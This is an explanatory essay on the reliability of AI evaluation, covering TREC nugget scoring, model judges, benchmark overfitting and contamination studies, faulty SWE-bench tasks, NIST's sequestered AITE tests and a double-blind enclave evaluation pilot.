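Many current systems write an answer instead of returning a list of documents. TREC scores these answers with nuggets, short statements of what a good answer must contain. In 2003, for example, TREC asked systems what a golden parachute is. The assessor listed six nuggets, including that it pays executives who lose their jobs, that the payment is usually very generous, and that the US tax authority can tax it.

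In the 2025 RAG track, assessors first judged passages for relevance and wrote a short sentence for each relevant one they found. They then refined these sentences into a list of nuggets. TREC requires systems to cite documents for each sentence they write, and Soboroff and Awad describe how assessors check a system's answer:

1. The assessor decides whether the cited document is relevant to the topic.
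2. If it is, the assessor decides whether it supports the sentence.
3. If it does, the assessor looks for any nuggets that the sentence covers.

Suppose a system writes four sentences about golden parachutes.

| Sentence | Relevant document? | Supports the sentence? | Nuggets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays executives who lose their jobs. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The payment is usually very generous. | Yes | No | None, because the citation fails |
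| The tax authority can tax it. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| One bank gave its chief executive such a contract. | Yes | Yes | None |

In a simple version of the calculation, recall is the share of nuggets that the answer covers, here 2/6, or 0.33. Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that earn credit, here 2/4, or 0.5. The answer's second sentence states a required fact but earns no credit because the system cited the wrong document for it.

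This procedure catches an invented claim if the citation doesn't support it. It doesn't check whether the claim is true, so a system can get credit for repeating an error from a relevant document. It also doesn't check whether another document supports a sentence with a bad citation, or measure how well the answer reads. Soboroff and Awad point out that an answer would get the same score with its sentences in random order.

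Assessors also disagree about nuggets. When different people judged the answers to the 2003 definition questions, Voorhees found a tau of 0.848 between the resulting system rankings, whereas document judgments typically give values above 0.9. Two systems' scores had to differ by more than 0.1 before the risk of ranking them wrongly on another set of questions fell below 5%.

### Why each new answer needs a new judgment

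Each document keeps its number in the collection, so when a new system retrieves a judged document, NIST's scoring program can look up the old judgment. When a new system writes an answer instead, the text is new and nobody has judged its sentences. Even the same system may write something different the next day. TREC's older question-answering tracks had the same problem. NIST could partly solve it for short factual answers by having a program look for known patterns of correct answers, but Voorhees says researchers should use this method with care.

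Researchers can reuse the list of nuggets for a topic, but someone still has to check each new answer's citations and match its sentences to the list. The list can also go out of date, as document judgments do. If assessors write nuggets only from the passages they have read, a new system gets no credit for an important fact it found elsewhere.

Groups submitted 76 runs with written answers to the 2025 RAG track. If assessors judged 20 topics and each answer had ten sentences, they would have to check 15,200 sentences, and they could not reuse those judgments to score the next year's systems. Soboroff and Awad call the lack of reusable collections a barrier to research that depends on data.

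### Language models as judges

One way to reduce the work is to have a language model make the judgments. For its 2026 round, TREC planned a track called AutoJudge, in which researchers test automatic and partly automatic ways of assessing the answers from three other tracks. If a model could judge new answers as reliably as a person, researchers could score a new system on old topics for little more than the cost of computer time.

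Voorhees had a language model judge about 80,000 documents from the 1999 collection that human assessors had already judged, though she describes herself as dubious about the idea. The overlap between the model's judgments and the human ones was 0.356, near the low end of the range for pairs of people. The 129 original runs ranked fairly similarly under both sets of judgments, with a tau of 0.88 for mean average precision.

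But some of the differences were very large. One run with human help fell 74 places, so it must have started in the top 55. The ten best runs in the original scores all had human help, so a judge that is unreliable on such runs could be wrong about which systems are best. Voorhees does not name the model, and a newer one might do better. But her result shows that a judge can have high average agreement and still make serious errors about one group of systems.

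One possible reason a model would misjudge these runs in particular is that a careful human searcher finds relevant documents whose wording is very different from the topic's, which the model does not recognise as relevant. If so, a model judge would be least reliable on systems that are better than the model.

The problem gets worse when the judge and the system are alike. Suppose system A uses a language model to choose ten documents, and people would accept seven of them. System B uses a better method, and people would accept nine of its ten. If the model from system A is also the judge, it will accept all ten documents it chose, but it might accept only eight of B's. The correct scores are 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, but the model's scores are 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. No system could beat A on this test, because the judge treats A's mistakes as correct answers.

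People also disagree in their judgments, which is an argument for accepting model judges. The tau of 0.88 is higher than the 0.848 between people who judged nuggets, although the figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, differences between human assessors tend to affect all systems alike, while a model judge that shares its errors with some systems raises only those systems' scores. Averaging over more topics will not remove that bias.

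Using a different model as the judge would help if the two models made different mistakes. But models trained on similar material may share many mistakes, as the image models that Mania and colleagues compared did.

It is safer to have people check a sample of the model's decisions, separately for systems that resemble the model and for those that don't. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 12% of the sentences from similar systems and 4% of those from other systems. If people checked 200 accepted sentences from each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points, small enough to detect the eight-point gap. Soboroff and Awad say that the automatic methods now under development all start from the view that evaluation requires human understanding and judgment.

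## How much overfitting replications of AI benchmarks have found

To check for overfitting, machine learning researchers build a new test set by following the same procedure as the original, run existing models on both sets, and compare the scores and rankings. TREC never ran this experiment, but researchers have done it with photographs, handwritten digits and school mathematics. Kaggle's competitions allow a similar comparison without a new test set.

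### What a drop in score can mean

Most models score lower on the fresh test set, but the drop alone is not evidence of overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues split this drop into three parts: overfitting to the old items, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and chance. Chance matters little in a large test, since a score on 10,000 items is accurate to within about one percentage point. But one model's scores are not enough to separate overfitting from difficulty.

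Models from different years make this easier, because later ones have usually had more tuning on the old test. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Old test | New test, if its items are just harder | New test, if later models overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 60 | 69 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Late | 90 | 80 | 76 |

If the new items are just harder, every model loses ten points and later models keep their gains over earlier ones. If later models overfitted, a gain of 20 points on the old test shrinks to seven on the new one, and the models' ranking may also change. As in the Robust track, this comparison can't detect overfitting that raised every model's score equally.

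### New photographs for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues replicated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection the originals came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, choosing ones uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Two of the researchers labelled the new CIFAR-10 pictures, a job students had done for the original, and the team hired online workers to label the new photographs, as ImageNet's makers had.

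Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows a few of these results. An earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), reported drops of 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
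| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Early neural network | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, which is the opposite of what growing overfitting would produce. Part of the larger gain on CIFAR-10 is a ceiling effect, because the best model had only 1.6% of the old images left to get right. On a scale that allows for the ceiling, the best CIFAR-10 model is about as far ahead of the early network on the new images as on the old ones.

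The models' rankings also stayed much the same. The top model on the original ImageNet test fell to third on the new images and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%.

### Why the ImageNet scores fell

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new photographs were slightly harder than the originals. ImageNet's makers had asked several workers whether each candidate image showed, say, a goldfish, and kept the images that most workers accepted. Recht and colleagues tried three ways of using such votes to select images from the same pool. Models scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original test when the new images matched the old ones in their share of votes. The drop was 3.2 points for images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and scores rose by 2.1 points for the most accepted images. All three sets had correct labels, so the way the votes were used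 could change scores by about 14 points.

They could not explain why the matched set was so much harder when its images had slightly more votes than the old ones. They concluded that image models handled small changes in their data poorly.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, blame the matching instead. With only about ten workers per image, the share of votes is a noisy measure. A confusing picture that 60% of people would accept has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. Flickr has many such pictures, while ImageNet's makers had already removed most of them from their dataset. A new photograph with eight votes is therefore more likely than an old one with eight votes to have received a larger share than it would from people in general.

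To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. The workers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. Correcting for this bias explained most of the 11.7-point drop they studied, leaving 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5.

The two teams disagree about how brittle the models were, but neither thinks overfitting caused most of the drop. If the correction is right, overfitting that raised all scores equally can account for at most about five points of the drop, and probably less, because the remaining gap also includes the effects of any other differences between the two test sets.

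### The lost digits

A replication is more convincing if the new items come from the original batch. This was possible by accident for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Its makers built it in the early 1990s from a NIST collection and prepared 60,000 test images, but they released only 10,000 and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the missing details of the original processing from old descriptions and code, and rebuilt the other 50,000 images, which no one could have used to tune a model in the meantime.

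| Model | Errors on the 10,000 published images | Errors on the 50,000 recovered images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did worse on the recovered images, but by less than half a percentage point. Some of the increases in error were substantial in relative terms, and the best model made a third more errors. The ranking barely changed, as only two of the 45 pairs among the ten models Yadav and Bottou list changed order.

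Part of this small drop may come from a different group of writers rather than from overfitting. Just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in almost half of the published images, and their digits are comparatively clean.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing models on the same images, which makes the comparisons more precise than the individual scores. Suppose one model misclassifies 200 of the 10,000 images and a second misclassifies 170, with 40 images that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. We can still conclude at the 95% confidence level that the second model is better, even if this is one of about 4,500 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it from the second model's 1.7%. These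 figures assume that researchers planned the comparisons in advance, so they show why rankings stay reliable longer than scores, but not exactly how long.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests provide evidence on a much larger scale. Contestants receive all the test items without the answers. Kaggle divides the items into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Contestants don't know which items are in which part. If the division is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a gap between a contestant's scores on them is a fairly direct measure of overfitting.

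In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the public and private parts of the test set in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Their most detailed results covered 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was under two points, and the private score was about as likely to be the higher one as the public score. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had an obvious flaw, such as a split that was not really random, data from only seven people, or a test part with as few as 90 items.

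Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests. Two of these contests had almost no gap between public and private scores. In the other two the gap was about one point, and in one of those the private scores were higher. Individual contests had received up to 35,000 submissions.

There were some signs of mild overfitting. Gaps too large for chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, the pattern tuning would produce. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clear case from a contest on Higgs boson data. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one.

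Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items as reasonable protection against overfitting. They consider differences between test sets a bigger problem than reuse. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives the example of a brain-tumour contest where the public and private scores were on entirely different scales.

Kaggle contests may understate how much overfitting happens elsewhere. Contestants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to overfit to the public one. A company that announces a model's score on a public benchmark lacks that incentive because no private score follows.

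### When the test is in the training data

In those years, people usually trained image models on a fixed set of labelled pictures that did not include the test. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so their training data is much more likely to contain test questions.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several large collections of training text for benchmark questions. In one of them, DCLM-baseline, it found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. If a model that would otherwise get 80% of MMLU right had memorised every leaked question, its score would rise by 27.7% of the missing 20 points, or about 5.5 points. A model that would otherwise get 50% would gain almost 14 points. Contamination can therefore distort the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

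*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) replicated GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team paid people to write new problems without help from any language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the new problems to the original ones in number of steps and size of answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained, and the team kept them private.

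They then tested how similar the two sets were. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, but that group is too small to detect a slight difference in difficulty. The best check was to run two models trained on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out. They did about equally well on both sets. NIST's Robust track had no control of this kind.

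Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. The margin of error on 1,205 problems is roughly two points, so a drop of eight points is far too large to be chance, but a drop of one or two could be. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

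Memorised problems seem to explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, yet those models' scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other developers collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. Choosing by score is ordinary adaptive reuse, so the eight points do not measure contamination alone.

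### Contamination studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more directly by causing it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a small model on three copies of six whole benchmarks, mixed with ordinary examples. The model averaged 53.3%, which was 10.8 points higher than the 42.5% it averaged when trained on ordinary examples alone. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the average to 61.2%, so contamination took far less training but raised scores less.

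Whether accidental contamination changes rankings is less clear. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models' scores on 3,691 test questions with their scores on paraphrases of those questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Models that the researchers had contaminated on purpose moved sharply, so the method can detect memorised wording. It is less suited to detecting memorised facts, because a model that has learned the answer to a leaked question may still give it when the wording changes.

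*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, could reproduce complete test questions and answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

But giving no credit for leaked questions is too harsh a correction. Suppose 20 of 100 questions leaked, and a model correctly answers 18 of those and 62 of the other 80. Its raw score is 80%. With no credit for leaked questions, its score falls to 62%, but on the questions that did not leak, it is 77.5%. If the leaked questions were of typical difficulty, contamination added 2.5 points, not 18. Ranking models by their zero-credit scores mostly measures how many of the questions each model has seen.

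Leading models also show signs of contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removed an answer option from multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to supply it. All three succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. A model that can recall a wrong option word for word has probably seen the question before, but the test doesn't measure how much that raised the model's score.

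### Private variants and lucky winners

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak, because visitors ask their own, but developers could still choose which of their private versions to publish. To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, so any difference between their scores had to be due to chance. They also submitted two different versions of the model, as a real developer would, and nine models from other companies or groups ranked between them.

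Those nine places overstate the harm, because choosing the version that people really prefer is legitimate, and only the part of the gap that comes from luck is a problem. One version scored 1,059, with a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the higher-scoring of two equally good versions would gain about six points on average from luck, and the highest-scoring of 27 would gain about 20. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only about 53% of the votes between them, but a smaller gain can change the order of closely matched models.

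The website's operators told TechCrunch in 2025 that they invited every developer to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to submit more tests was not unfair to the others. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but the published scores would still be too high.

A simple solution is to choose the version of a model with one set of votes and score it with another. This keeps lucky votes from inflating the chosen version's score, but it doesn't remove the effect of building a model specifically to please Arena's visitors. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same principle to developers who try many prompts and report the best one's score. Its method repeatedly splits the test items, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to score it.

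### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Errors in a benchmark's items can also make its scores misleading, even if the test set has never been reused. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older benchmark.

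OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details missing from the task description. One failed correct solutions that lacked a function called "get_annotation". Other tests checked for additional work, such as fixes to three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

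The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a capable model without inside knowledge might be unable to score much above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room for progress.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 rounds on each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores, but it reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, which is a rough upper limit on the gain from contamination in that group, because the model may have solved some by inference or luck.

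Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but a faulty test can also favor a contaminated model. If a test requires the function name "get_annotation" and the task description doesn't give it, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while a model that is better at programming but has never seen the fix fails. A higher score on such tasks may reflect only memorization.

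OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

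The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that top score must have come from broken tasks. One reason a model can pass a broken task is that tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers thought the main fault was that an incomplete fix could pass. Replacing the tasks with fresh ones from the same source would not have helped, because SWE-bench Pro was itself a fresh set and had many of the same faults.

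### How the effects compare

The figures below come from different benchmarks and measures, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Cause | Where researchers looked | Approximate effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the test | Kaggle contests | Usually less than 1 point |
| Tuning on the test, perhaps with easier old items | MNIST | 0.1 to 0.4 points |
| Harder new items | ImageNet | About 8 of the 11.7 points |
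| Contamination, similar training data and tuning together | GSM8k | 0 to 8 points |
| Deliberate training on the test | Six benchmarks, one small model | 11 points |
| Faulty test cases | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 16 points lost |
| Faulty test cases | SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of tasks, with errors in both directions |

Ordinary tuning has the smallest effect in these studies, although Kaggle's limit on submissions may have helped keep it small. An evaluator that only restricts how often developers can submit therefore does not address the larger problems. Experts also need to check even private questions for faults.

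## Tests whose data never leaves the evaluator

A sequestered test reverses TREC's arrangement to guard against contamination. The developer gives the evaluator its software or access to it. The evaluator runs the software on secret items and returns only scores.

NIST has used this arrangement for years. In its plan for a test of software that detects activities in camera footage, NIST (2021) requires participants to submit a program that responds to a standard set of commands. NIST runs each program on its own hardware, with footage that participants never see, and posts the scores on a public leaderboard.

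This arrangement depends much less on participants' honesty than TREC does, because groups hand over their finished programs without seeing the questions and so can't tailor the programs to those questions. But NIST has to install and run other people's software, and developers have to trust NIST with it.

### What can still get out

Keeping test items secret doesn't stop a developer from learning from scores. Even the majority-vote attack works when the attacker can't see the questions. The attacker submits programs instead of random answer sheets. Each program answers yes or no based on some arbitrary feature of each image, such as whether the sum of certain pixel values is odd, and the attacker then combines the programs that happen to score highest.

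On 10,000 yes-or-no items, the combined program would score about 52% after 100 submissions and 57% after 1,000, but only 50% on fresh items. A large test and a limit on submissions therefore keep this leak small. The evaluator can reduce it further by publishing only clear improvements, as the Ladder does.

The submitted program could also send the test items to its developer if it can reach the internet while it runs, so the evaluator has to cut off its connection. The evaluator also has to be careful with error messages, because when a program crashes on an unusual image, its developer will want the log, which may describe the image.

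Evaluators also reveal information about a private test when they explain the task. AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to hazardous requests, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. A developer can use the public prompts to check that its system works, but can also train on them. After that, a higher score on private prompts in the same style can't show whether the model has become safer in general or only better at handling that style of prompt.

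NIST partly addressed this in its 2021 test by including surprise activities alongside known ones, and footage from an unknown facility. The software received information about the surprise activities and the facility only while it was running, so developers could prepare for the general task but not for those details.

The largest leak occurs when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Most outsiders test a commercial model through its API, the interface that customers' programs use to send it requests, so the developer receives every prompt in readable form. A single test can therefore reveal every question, whereas each score reveals only a little. The developer doesn't receive the answer key, but it could have experts or another model answer the questions.

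Developers can promise not to store the prompts, and contracts can forbid training on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts could still leak into training by accident. The evaluator has no direct way to check.

### NIST's face tests

In NIST's tests of face software, developers submit compiled programs. NIST runs them on photographs and records the output without needing to know how the programs work. Some tests require a program to determine whether two photographs show the same person, while others require it to estimate someone's age.

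Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* describes one round of age-estimation results. The new entries were yoti-004, from the British company Yoti, and privately-000, from the Swiss company Privately. Privately's entry was its first, which suggests that the numbers count submissions from zero. If they do, Yoti's was its fifth. Developers submit new versions after seeing their scores, which is the usual route to overfitting.

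But the test is so large that luck with particular photographs hardly matters. Yoti's chief executive cites results on 917,582 mugshots of white people aged 18 to 30. If a program's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years, its average error over that many photographs has a standard error of 0.0016 years, or about half a day, so a company can't gain a noticeable lead by picking the luckiest of five equally good versions.

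A developer could still tune its software to a kind of photograph. Mugshots have similar lighting and poses, and a developer could learn from its scores which training material helps with them. More mugshots wouldn't reveal this, so NIST would need photographs from a source it had never used for scoring. It could then run old and new versions of each program on both the mugshots and the new photographs. If the newer versions improved much less on the new photographs, that would be evidence of overfitting to the mugshots. Developers hand over working programs, so NIST could do this without their help, much as Cornell did with its frozen copies of SMART.

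The rankings already differ between sets of results. On the measure that Yoti's chief executive highlighted, which groups mugshots by the distance in pixels between the eyes, Yoti came first and Innovatrics second and fourth. In the overall mugshot category, Innovatrics took the first two places and Yoti was fourth. Regula led the ranking by geography. These differences may reflect real strengths, so they aren't evidence of overfitting, but they let several companies advertise a first place.

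Companies advertise their results from this test, whereas TREC restricts such claims. Yoti's chief executive, for example, said NIST's results supported the company's own tests, which opponents of the technology had dismissed as untrustworthy. Yoti had revenue of £29 million in 2025 and supplies large social media platforms. A good score may be worth a lot to it, so NIST would be unwise to let companies run the test themselves.

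Running the software also lets NIST measure its speed. Privately's chief executive reported that the company's program took about 64 milliseconds per estimate. The program is under 20 megabytes, so it is easy to send to NIST. A frontier model is much larger, and its developer would lose far more if someone copied it.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) announced a sequestered test for more general AI models, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. Its first three tasks are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

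AITE has two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a task and a dataset that others can't access, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST supplies the prompts and does the scoring, so developers have less room to choose favourable settings. Data providers also know the test items, so the test's secrecy depends on them as well as on NIST.

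In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) sets out four phases:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of further tests and models, to practise working with outsiders.
2. It accepts a small number and tries more kinds of task.
3. It accepts a large number.
4. It keeps expanding and adapts the programme to new needs.

The road map gives no dates for these phases because their timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, a fully automated process, and enough security to hold sensitive but unclassified government data.

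### Worse than guessing

The table combines the test sizes in NIST's *AITE Overview* with the scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results* for an unnamed open-source model, "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better. The last column is a calculation from the scoring rules, not a NIST result.

| Test | Trials | Model's error (95% interval) | Error without looking at the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | At most 0.22 |
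| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492–0.5721) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309–0.104) | Depends on the weights |

In the genome test, the model sees a picture of DNA sequencing data with a list of variants, places where the person's DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. It has to decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) defines the score as the average of two error rates, the share of faulty lists the model accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects. A model that always answers "all correct" accepts every faulty list and rejects no correct ones, so it scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

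The example model's error of 0.56 is therefore worse than guessing, and chance is a poor explanation because the whole interval is above 0.5. Reversing all its answers would lower the error to 0.44. The model must have responded to something connected with the right answer, but in the wrong direction. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, so perhaps many of the images are misleading. The model may also have misinterpreted the prompt, or the scoring program may have parsed its replies incorrectly. Scattered mistakes in the answer key are less likely to be the cause, since they would normally pull a score towards 0.5, not past it.

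The quantum-dot result is also worse than an uninformed answer, but for a different reason. Quantum dots are tiny structures that trap single electrons, and the model has to give the probabilities that an image shows no dot, one dot or two. According to NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), the score for an image is the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose the image certainly shows one dot. A model that answers one-third for every state has an error of

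((1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)²)/3 = 0.22.

If the correct answer is less certain, the error is smaller. The example model's 0.27 is higher, but the model may still be fairly good at recognising dots, because overconfidence alone could explain the poor score. A model that is completely certain and wrong gets an error of 0.67 on that image. If the example model and the answer key were always completely certain, an average error of 0.27 would mean the model was right about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for picking a state at random.

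In the third test, the model must classify whether three frames from a video show a public safety event. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) uses a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms, so the score of 0.0688 means little without the weights. If missed events had a weight of 0.1 and false alarms 0.9, a model that always answered "no" would score 0.1. The interval is also wide, with an upper end more than three times the lower, possibly because few of the 3,000 trials contain an event.

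The example model came out in autumn 2025, and NIST dates the data for the quantum-dot and genome tests to April 2026. The model's training data is therefore very unlikely to have included those test images, although it may have included related material.

### What AITE leaves open

NIST can run an open-source model on its own machines, but a company with a closed model may refuse to send it. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* accepts any model that can "adhere to the API" and meets the evaluation rules, and promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information. It doesn't specify whether developers must send NIST their models or may keep them on their own servers. If a company kept its model, it would receive the test images the first time NIST used them, and the test would no longer be sequestered.

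The road map sets no limit on resubmission. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a long queue might slow developers down. The participation agreement that every entrant must accept could also set a limit. NIST posts results for all submitted systems with the names of their organisations. This should stop a developer from hiding its bad attempts, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena, but the developer can still learn from them.

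NIST could also publish less precise scores. If half the lists in the genome test are correct, changing one answer moves the average error rate by 0.0001, the last decimal place that NIST reports. A developer could therefore tell from the score whether a small change to its model had gained or lost a single item. The margin of error is more than 100 times that size, so other readers would lose almost no useful information if NIST rounded to two decimal places.

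NIST scheduled the evaluation period to start in August 2026. On 14 August, its results page still listed only the example model, which is too little evidence to judge whether companies will take part or whether the tests can distinguish between good models.

### A test that neither side can copy

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a way to test a closed model without giving the evaluator the model or showing the developer the questions. Google DeepMind, where all three work, tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

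The pilot had two parts. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had never given to any model. In the second, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, another non-profit, makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and that the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

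The model and the prompts meet in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. The company that owns the computer can switch the enclave off but can't read what is inside. Trask and colleagues explain how each side checks the enclave before trusting it with anything, a process called remote attestation:

1. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
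2. The chip signs a report of these fingerprints with a private key, derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer's certificate lets outsiders check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Each side sends the enclave a new random number, which the report must include. This prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a current one.
4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to.
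5. If they match, Google sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts, through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.

After both sides approve the test code, the enclave runs it and sends the results to the recipients they agreed on.

Attestation proves which software is running, but that software could still be harmful. For example, it might copy the prompts into a file and send it to Google. Each side therefore needs to inspect the other's code, which may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide the sensitive parts of its code and restrict those parts to calling approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as one that adds two lists of numbers. The evaluator then knows, without reading the hidden code, that it can't leak the prompts.

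The pilot didn't fully achieve this, and the evaluators had to take several things on trust.

| What they had to trust | Why |
|---|---|
| Parts of Google's code | Google would have had to rebuild the model's software from open-source parts, which was too much work for the pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted it. |
| The operating system | The source is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to check its fingerprint, because the build uses private signing keys. |
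| The attestation service | Google's own services signed and verified the report. |
| The chips | Manufacturers keep their lowest-level software closed. |

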